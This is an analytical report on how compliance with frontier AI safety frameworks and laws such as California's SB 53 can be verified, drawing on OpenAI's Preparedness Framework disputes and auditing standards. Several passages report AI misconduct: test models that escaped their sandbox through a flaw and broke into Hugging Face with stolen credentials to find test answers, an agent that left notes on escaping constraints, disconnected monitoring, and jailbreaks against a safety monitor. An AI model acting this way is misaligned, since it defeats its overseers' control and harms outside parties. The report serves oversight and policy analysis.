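# Verifying Compliance with Underspecified AI Safety Standards

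## What AI safety standards require and who checks them

AI safety standards are written rules for how the companies that build the most capable AI models test those models for dangerous abilities and limit the harm they could do. Companies wrote the earliest standards for themselves. The European Union included related duties in its 2024 AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. Verifying compliance means finding out whether a developer does what the rules require, using better evidence than the developer's word. This is difficult because many of the rules are underspecified, which means that someone who knew every fact about a company's conduct could still be unable to tell from the text whether the company had complied.

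### Frontier developers, safety frameworks and system cards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier AI" for highly capable AI that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A legislature needs a criterion that is easier to measure, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) uses computing power. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have heavier duties.

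A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Twelve companies had one as of May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The frameworks deal mostly with catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that a developer can no longer direct or stop its model. Governments and companies endorsed the practice in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

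The core of a framework is a conditional promise that if the model can do X, the developer will apply safeguard Y. To write one, the developer picks a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and works out how a model might contribute to it. The developer then sets a threshold, the level of capability at which it must apply the safeguard. This might be the ability to guide someone with a basic biology degree through making a known pathogen. Staff or outside testers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, and compare the results with the threshold. If the model has reached it, the developer must put the safeguard in place before going further. The safeguard could be a filter that blocks answers about pathogens, or tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training.

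Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta and found that they shared a broad structure but differed in terminology, procedure and who makes decisions. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together had the final word on whether some measures were sufficient, while OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee with an oversight role. The frameworks often did not state explicitly why a threshold was set where it was, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm.

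Keeping the promise can be expensive and slow a company's research. In August 2026, OpenAI's unreleased model Astra appeared to have reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, and described the new safeguards as a source of "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

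A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a particular model, describing the tests it ran and the safeguards it applied. It is the developer's own account of how, for that model, it kept the general promise in its framework. An outsider who wants to check a developer usually starts by comparing the system card with the framework.

### How frameworks acquired legal weight

California acted first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, such as thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and risks from using a model inside the company. The developer chooses what its framework says about these subjects, but breaks the law if it doesn't follow it. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI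 Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state published recommendations for further safety legislation on 18 November 2026, which are not yet binding.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, but in an accompanying memorandum she criticized its broad obligations as "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final version, from March 2026, closely follows California's law but adds a filing duty. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026,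 so developers can register before the Act takes effect.

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, and places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary general-purpose AI Code of Practice, final since July 2025, whose signatories commit to writing and following a safety framework. Under the Act as adopted, the duties have applied since August 2025 and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with a longer transition for models already on the market.

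The two American laws share several duties beyond the framework. A large developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. In California, a system card containing this information is enough. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but it must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks it finds in its internal use of its models. In California, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

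California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that this period begins when the company determines that an incident occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one did. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes, adds independent compliance audits.

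Leaving the content of frameworks to the developers was deliberate. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that each company is held to a somewhat different standard, which it wrote and may revise.

### Who does the checking

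Homewood and colleagues describe a gap in knowledge between the people who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else, including customers, governments, many of the company's own employees and, to a degree, its board. These groups need someone to check on their behalf whether the company is following the framework.

It is not entirely clear who checks whether developers comply with California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the Attorney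 General. The objection looks right on the text as enacted. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries, and the Attorney General can sue, but the law creates no power of inspection and requires nobody to examine regularly whether a developer followed its framework. *Trust but Verify* also calls for California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", so the dispute is partly about whether to describe the law as it stands or as the state might yet implement it.

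SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation of the Act to the Attorney General on reasonable grounds. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, will oversee the developers, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help it review their frameworks. DIGIT can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. Those rules might in time make some of the open-ended wording more specific. In the European Union, the Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Developers can also hire a reviewer voluntarily. By 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both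 committed to outside reviews of their compliance.

### Compliance, adequacy and evaluation

People who ask whether a developer is "meeting safety standards" may be asking any of three questions. One is whether it kept its commitments, which are single promises or duties that can each be checked separately. Homewood and colleagues call an outside check of this kind a compliance review, and reserve "audit" for work that tends to be more formal and often tests compliance with law.

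An adequacy review assesses whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the developer followed it exactly. An evaluation tests what the model can do and under what conditions.

In the biology example, a developer has promised to test whether each new model can help with pathogens before releasing it. A reviewer can use dated test logs to check compliance with that promise without knowing any biology, but needs biologists to judge adequacy, which is whether the tests would catch a dangerous model. The model's score is a matter of evaluation. A good score doesn't answer the other two questions, since a company that skipped half its procedures may still produce a harmless model. Perfect compliance also does little good if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would score below it.

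In July 2026, two OpenAI models under internal test escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of this triggered SB 53, and OpenAI disclosed the event voluntarily. Under the Act, a "critical safety incident" must involve death or bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The only other qualifying event is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company does not by itself fit any of these definitions. OpenAI therefore apparently did not breach its reporting duty, although the models had shown a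 serious capability for intrusion and the rule had failed to bring it to the state's attention. The following month, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

### Two kinds of behavioural change

Standards exist to change behaviour, a word with two easily confused meanings. Model behaviour is what an AI system does across a stated range of situations. For example, a model's behaviour has changed if it used to give laboratory instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen and, after further training, declines to, even when the user rewords the request or claims to be a doctor.

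Developer conduct is what the company does, such as testing, delaying, restricting and reporting. OpenAI's pause on Astra was a change in conduct. It left the model as capable as before, so a test of the model alone would not have detected it. Conversely, a new model may refuse more requests because its training data changed, even if the company made no decision about safety. Evidence of a change in the model therefore cannot simply count as evidence of a change in conduct, or vice versa. Most of the legal duties described above concern the company.

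### From text to consequence

Any check of a safety commitment has five linked parts: a text, a criterion, evidence, a verdict and a consequence. For example, SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". If a developer therefore promises to hold such a review before any extensive internal use, that promise is the text.

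The reviewer judges the promise against a criterion, and here the reviewer has to supply part of that criterion because the Act does not define "extensively". The word could mean use across the whole company, or any use on the code that runs the company's products, however few people are involved.

The next step is to examine the evidence. Suppose the access logs show that forty engineers began using the model on product code on 1 March, that the safety review took place on 10 March, and that the whole company received access on 15 March, and nobody disputes these dates. Under the company-wide reading, the developer kept its promise with five days to spare, but under the other reading it broke the promise on the first day. The verdict depends on which reading the reviewer chooses, because the text allows both. The verdict's assurance level, meaning how much confidence it deserves, also depends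 on the reviewer's access to evidence. A reviewer who read the logs can be more confident than one who only interviewed the managers.

A finding of noncompliance may lead to a lawsuit, a delayed release, a correction in the next system card, or very little. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties. For voluntary reviews, Homewood and colleagues describe a range of responses. In the lightest, the company announces that a review took place but does not delay the release, whatever the reviewer found.

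## How safety requirements leave room for more than one reading

A reviewer with full access to a company's records may still be unable to judge compliance because a requirement is unclear. SB 53, for example, does not define "extensively", and companies' own frameworks contain many more such gaps. The reviewer may have to supply a scale, a starting point, a list of covered models, a test or a date. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has gaps of every kind. It tracks three areas of capability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and the more dangerous Critical. Its wording is not necessarily looser than that of other frameworks, but outsiders publicly disputed what it required in February and July 2026, and those disputes show how the gaps affect compliance reviews in practice.

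### Six kinds of gap

Some requirements rely on an evaluative word without saying how to measure it. Before OpenAI releases a model that has reached High capability, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not state how unlikely such harm must become.

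OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), on a coding model released that February, shows how much room safety requirements can leave for interpretation. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a safeguard across a set of forbidden requests. They found six that worked completely against the model's automated monitor. The UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours, and it succeeded roughly 78% of the time when allowed 200 attempts. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still found the risk sufficiently minimized, partly because the company expected to detect and ban users who got through. A stricter reviewer could accept all these numbers and reach the opposite conclusion without contradicting the framework.

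The EU Code of Practice also leaves room for more than one reading. Its signatories set their own criteria for when a systemic risk is "acceptable", add a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead. A reviewer can check whether a provider wrote down its criteria and applied them. But two providers with very different tolerances for risk could both follow the procedure, since the Code sets no common figure for acceptable risk.

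A requirement can be unclear about when it begins to apply. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment (the danger that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. The framework gives no number of users, tasks or machines at which internal use becomes large-scale, so a reviewer faces the same choice as with SB 53's "extensively".

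Safety rules also have to define which models they cover. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but it covers minor updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI would have to test an update to find out whether it meets this condition, but the framework requires the standard tests only for covered models. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, decides whether the framework applies.

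Other clauses specify a threshold but not how to measure it. A model reaches High in AI self-improvement when its impact, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI ruled this out for GPT-5.3-Codex based on two tests. In one, the model had to reproduce code changes from a large internal repository, and in the other it had to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. Such an assistant would need both skills, but neither test measures how much more the researchers get done. Timing research teams with and without the model would fit the text equally well and might give a different answer.

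It is hard to show that a developer has broken a commitment that has no deadline. OpenAI undertakes to investigate reported violations of the framework "appropriately" and to correct those it can substantiate, but it sets no completion date, so an investigation still open after two years would not clearly breach the commitment. SB 53's 15-day limit for reporting incidents is much easier to check, although a reviewer still has to establish the day the developer "discovered" the incident.

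Finally, a discretion clause permits something without requiring it. Under OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including after release. A company that never reassessed a model after release would not contradict that sentence. More consequentially, the Preparedness Framework says OpenAI "could adjust" its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. If it does, it must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anyone can check whether the public acknowledgement exists, but OpenAI makes the judgement about overall risk.

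### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that label. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High threshold, but wrote that it could not rule this out because the model was the first to reach the marks it had set on all three of its hacking tests. In one of these tests, a set of 15 simulated network attacks, the model succeeded in 12.

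The framework has a table listing the risks and safeguards associated with High capability in separate columns. For High cyber capability, OpenAI lists three safeguards: tighter security, protection against misuse for external deployment, and the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. Only the risk column mentions the model's autonomy. There, OpenAI describes models that get around its sandboxes (closed test environments) or its monitoring, and so weaken its control over every other risk. It links this danger to cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack.

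In a note in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realized the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High cyber model required the misalignment safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did. Just before the note, however, the company conceded that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks.

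The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. The group added that if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the model had gone through the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy on the proxy tests, a result its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed.

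Both sides agreed on most of the facts, including that OpenAI had treated the model as High. OpenAI's card described internal use of the model and the monitoring of that use. The monitoring had begun five months earlier and examined the model's activity only after it had occurred. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. It did not argue that the internal use was too small to count.

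OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy, but their verdicts would differ even if they agreed that it had none. On OpenAI's reading, misalignment safeguards would then not be required, so the company complied. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI needed those safeguards as soon as it deployed a High model widely inside the company, and OpenAI's own description of its monitoring suggests that it did not meet this requirement.

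### Which reading fits the text better

The framework's text gives OpenAI's reading some support. The safeguards in each row of the table presumably respond to the risks in that row, and the risk of a model escaping its controls appears there only together with long-range autonomy. A second table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, also supports this reading. Its entry for long-range autonomy proposes a misalignment report for models that have High capability in one of the tracked areas, which one can read as a rule for models with both properties.

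The appendix on misalignment safeguards is harder to reconcile with the reading that only autonomous models need these safeguards. OpenAI lists the claims it could use to show that a High model is safe enough from misalignment, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". The company would support this claim with evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously as the threat model describes. A lack of autonomy therefore looks like one way of meeting the requirement rather than a reason the requirement never applied.

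If non-autonomy is a way of meeting the requirement, OpenAI has to demonstrate it with suitable evaluations, and the company said it had no robust ones. If autonomy is a precondition for the requirement, OpenAI only needs to lack evidence of it. In the system card, OpenAI assumed that High cyber capability was present because it could not rule it out, but proceeded as though long-range autonomy was absent, even though it could not measure that robustly.

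The available evidence on autonomy was also mixed. OpenAI itself wrote that the results of the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model early, found it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Neither finding shows that the model could run a whole attack undirected, with social engineering where needed, as the framework's definition requires, but together they make it hard to treat proxy tests as having settled the question.

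Outside readers mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, writing from the Midas Project's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, says the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. Some of these readers already campaign for stricter rules. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, also said that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. On balance, the critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI's reading is strained but not absurd, so a dispute can continue when nobody has the authority to settle it before release.

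### What changed afterwards

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances applies only to the ban on false or misleading statements. If OpenAI honestly misread its own framework, the exception might therefore protect it against a charge of misleading the public, but it would not excuse a failure to install required safeguards.

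It is also unclear whether the system card's note triggered SB 53's duty to publish a revised framework within 30 days, which applies only to material changes. The note changed nothing if it only explained what the framework had always meant. But if the critics were right about the original meaning, the note weakened the rule, and OpenAI was arguably required to publish a revised framework.

It is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework is the document that SB 53 makes binding. Nolan's February article treated the framework's commitments as legally binding in California, but Nolan's July article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (2026), described the same framework as voluntary. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework may have been written with SB 53 in mind, since it defines loss of control partly through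 a list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) that also appears in SB 53.

In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public since then.

OpenAI had promised in the system card to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but gave no date. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. The next day, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that another version was in preparation. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the page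 on the earlier update of the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use, but the disputed clause appears unchanged.

In practice, OpenAI went further than its written policy. By August, it required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest released model at the time, used tools during reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evaluations. This rule depends on general capability and tool use, so it applies without anyone first measuring long-range autonomy.

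Meanwhile, models were becoming more likely to meet the condition that OpenAI had read into the clause. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI described an internal model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. The model had shown unwanted behaviour that the existing deployment tests missed. If such a model also had High cyber capability, the misalignment safeguards would apply to it under either reading.

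### The Hugging Face breach and the Critical threshold

The break-in at Hugging Face in July tested the framework's wording again, this time at the higher threshold. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so it could measure how well they could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected their sandbox to outside software libraries. They moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, because they had inferred that it might store the answers to their test.

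Under the framework, a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that, with tools and without human intervention, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) The second is that it can devise and execute novel cyberattack strategies against hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

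Several safety advocates told Nolan that the models seemed to have crossed the threshold. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported this, but he also said the phrase "all severity levels" might require a more serious class of exploit than the breach involved, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and said it was reviewing the incident.

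Even without that phrase, a single break-in could hardly satisfy the zero-day description, which also requires success in "many" systems that are both hardened and critical. The framework leaves open how many systems count as "many" and whether a platform for sharing AI models is a critical system. A reviewer would need a series of tests on different targets and would have to decide which severity levels to include.

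The description of novel attacks fits the breach much better. It does not mention severity levels or require a zero-day. The models had a general goal, to do well on a hacking test, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. They carried out the whole operation, from the sandbox to another company's systems. It remains uncertain whether the targets were "hardened" and the strategy "novel". Using stolen credentials is an old method. But in the risk column, OpenAI gives operations "involving novel zero-days" as an example of novel cyber operations, and the models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape. In February the company relied on the risk column to narrow the duty to install safeguards. If that column is a proper guide to the table's meaning, it should also count in July, when it favours the wider reading of Critical.

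OpenAI took the other view, at least for one of the models. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated both descriptions and stated that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical. It did not explain how the breach bore on that assessment. It also did not name the unreleased, more capable model that had taken part, though it made clear that this was not Astra. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, and on 1 September it designated Astra as Critical. The short explanation in the September announcement refers to finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and leaves out "all severity levels". It is only a summary for general readers, but the omission suggests that the phrase may matter less to the company's judgement than it did in the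 public argument.

The breach also reopened the February dispute. Press reports said the models had operated independently for days, which Johnston took as clear proof of long-range autonomy. He asked where the misalignment safeguards were, now that OpenAI's own condition seemed to have been met. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that before the incident it had not monitored every training run and every use of a model with tools. This does not establish that OpenAI violated the framework. The disputed clause concerns large-scale internal deployment, so someone would first have to decide whether an evaluation counts as deployment.

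### The breach and SB 53's "critical safety incident"

Press accounts of the law made it look simpler than it is. KQED reported that developers must tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This summary omits the clause that most closely fits the events of July, which covers models that deceive their developer.

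The parts of the definition that require injury or catastrophic harm are fairly easy to apply. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models for a time, but nobody reported an injury, and nothing known about the breach comes near the Act's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The deception clause requires neither, but the model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The sandbox was a control, and the models subverted it. It is less clear that they did so by deception, because the Act does not define the term. Exploiting a software flaw is more like picking a lock than telling a lie, although one could argue that any attack that tricks a system into granting access is deceptive. Using stolen credentials looks more like deception, but the models used them against Hugging Face, and the Act refers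 to deception of the developer.

The exclusion for evaluations appears only in this clause, and it is narrower than KQED's summary suggests. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the deception has to occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking inside a closed environment and did not intend the models to escape. So the incident does not fall outside the law merely because the models were being tested. The exclusion would apply under a looser reading, in which a test of unrestrained hacking is also a test of whether models will subvert controls.

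Even a clear case of deception has to be reported only if it occurs "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Act doesn't define a baseline for the increase or a way to measure it. One reviewer might compare the models with their predecessors and see a large increase in what they could do unsupervised. Another might ask whether the episode made an attack with 50 victims noticeably more likely, and find too little evidence that it did. OpenAI probably did not have to report the breach, mainly because the escape doesn't fit the word "deceptive" well, but the statute supports that conclusion less firmly than the press accounts did.

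Some earlier episodes may fit the deception clause better than the sandbox escape does. A letter from 15 state attorneys general, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published on 3 August, cites press reports that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's internal constraints. It also cites reports of earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. A reviewer could more easily argue for deception if the agent hid the notes from OpenAI's staff or if a model covertly disabled the monitoring, but the reports quoted in the letter do not establish either.

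California's Attorney General is not among the 15 signatories, and the letter does not invoke SB 53. The signatories wrote that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They demanded that the company preserve its records of the breach and of its safety procedures for evaluations, and stop internal tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. None of these demands depended on whether the breach was a critical safety incident.

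## How precise a requirement must be before it can be audited

Accountants dealt with vague requirements long before AI safety frameworks existed. Companies hire them to check greenhouse gas figures, anti-bribery procedures and many other matters outside the financial accounts. The main international standard for this work is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It allows an auditor to accept an engagement only if there are suitable criteria, or benchmarks, for judging the client's conduct. If the criteria are unsuitable and the client can't fix them, the auditor must decline the work unless the law requires it. An auditor who proceeds with unsuitable criteria because the law requires it may not claim to have followed the standard. An auditor who discovers the problem after starting must consider withdrawing. One who stays must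 qualify the conclusion, make it adverse or decline to give one.

ISAE 3000 binds only auditors who claim to follow it, and a reviewer of AI safety frameworks may not be an accountant. The reason for requiring suitable criteria still applies to such a reviewer. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, warns that without them any conclusion is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding.

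### Five properties of a suitable criterion

The IAASB lists five characteristics of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. OpenAI's commitment to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing a model with High capability illustrates what each one requires.

A relevant criterion produces results that help the report's readers make decisions. Those readers include state officials, customers and the public, who want to know whether someone could use the released model to cause mass harm. The number of hours testers spent attacking the safeguards is easy to check but is little help in answering that question. The effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards is more relevant.

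A complete criterion includes everything that could reasonably change the readers' decisions. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied partly on banning users who got past its automated monitor, so a criterion that covered only the monitor would be incomplete. A criterion that counted the bans but ignored how much help each user had received before being banned would also be incomplete.

A requirement is reliable if different auditors, in similar circumstances, would judge the same thing reasonably consistently. OpenAI's commitment is not reliable in this sense because "sufficiently" does not specify how much risk may remain. A number would help only if the test conditions were also specified. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak would presumably have succeeded less often with five attempts than with the 200 it was allowed. If the criterion were "no jailbreak that works more than 5% of the time",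 auditors could still disagree unless it also specified the number of attempts, the hours available and the testers' access to the model.

Neutral criteria do not favor a particular result. A developer that chooses its pass mark after seeing the scores can choose one the model has already met, so the simplest protection is to record and date the mark before testing begins.

Readers also have to understand the result. ICAEW adds that a conclusion should not be open to significantly different interpretations. Few legislators know what a universal jailbreak is, so a report that mentioned one would have to explain the term.

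The IAASB leaves auditors to decide how much each characteristic matters in a given engagement, but it excludes vague descriptions of expectations outright. It also presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless there are indications to the contrary. This presumption helps little with SB 53, because developers write their own frameworks. ICAEW has a test that would often indicate that a legal criterion is unsuitable. If two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under a law, the law is probably too vague to serve as the criterion by itself. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a problem of this kind, because the same facts supported opposite verdicts.

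### What an auditor can still do with a vague criterion

Auditors offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, such as "the developer completed its safety review before deployment". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the developer's account is materially wrong.

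Suppose a developer claims that it reviews every model before extensive internal use and that its software blocks access until a reviewer signs off. To give reasonable assurance, an auditor would have to examine the design of that block and confirm that it exists, using evidence beyond interviews. If the audit opinion relied on the block, the auditor would also have to test whether it had worked. For limited assurance, it might be enough to interview staff, read the procedure and look at a few records.

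Limited assurance is not a way to audit a vague requirement, because ICAEW holds that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. Limited assurance reduces the amount of evidence the auditor collects, but no amount of evidence can settle what a word like "extensive" means. The IAASB also does not let an auditor switch from reasonable to limited assurance partway through because the evidence is insufficient.

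In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the auditor agree on exact steps, and the auditor carries them out and reports the factual findings without giving assurance. Readers draw their own conclusions. The IAASB's standard for this work, *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), requires a description of the steps that is not open to varying interpretations. A step such as "review cost allocations to determine if they are reasonable" is unlikely to qualify because readers could disagree about what "reasonable" means. Words like "significant" and "material" can cause the same problem, while "compare", "inspect" and "recalculate" are usually acceptable. If a law imposes an unclear term that nobody can change, the auditor can define it in the report.

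For SB 53's "extensively", the agreed step might be to list every employee account that used the model before the safety review, with dates. In the earlier example of the forty engineers, the auditor would report only the accounts and dates, leaving the official who reads the report to decide whether the use was extensive. The report would still be useful, because the official might otherwise never learn about the engineers. A company could choose steps that make it look good, but the IAASB requires auditors to refuse procedures they know are inappropriate for the purpose, such as those selected to bias readers.

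An auditor can also give assurance on only the clear part of a commitment. For OpenAI's commitment, the auditor might check whether the Safety Advisory Group met before the release and saw the test results, but give no opinion on whether the safeguards were sufficient. The IAASB allows this but notes that the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject. Readers can easily miss such a limit and mistake a statement like "Independent auditors confirm that the safety review took place" for approval of the safeguards.

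If the law is too loose, ICAEW suggests that management write a "basis of preparation", which explains how it applied the law to its business and why. The auditor's opinion then refers to both the law and the document. For example, a developer might state that it treats internal use as extensive once more than 25 employees use a model or the model can change product code. Under that definition, the forty engineers would put the company in breach on the first day, and two auditors with the same logs should readily agree on this.

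### Testing whether auditors agree

Under a working test drawn from these standards, a requirement is precise enough to audit when competent auditors with the same evidence reach the same verdict. The IAASB applies a similar test to agreed-upon procedures, expecting different auditors who carry out the same steps to get equivalent results. A regulator could run the test before a requirement takes effect by having two auditors independently assess the same file of commitments and evidence, then comparing their verdicts.

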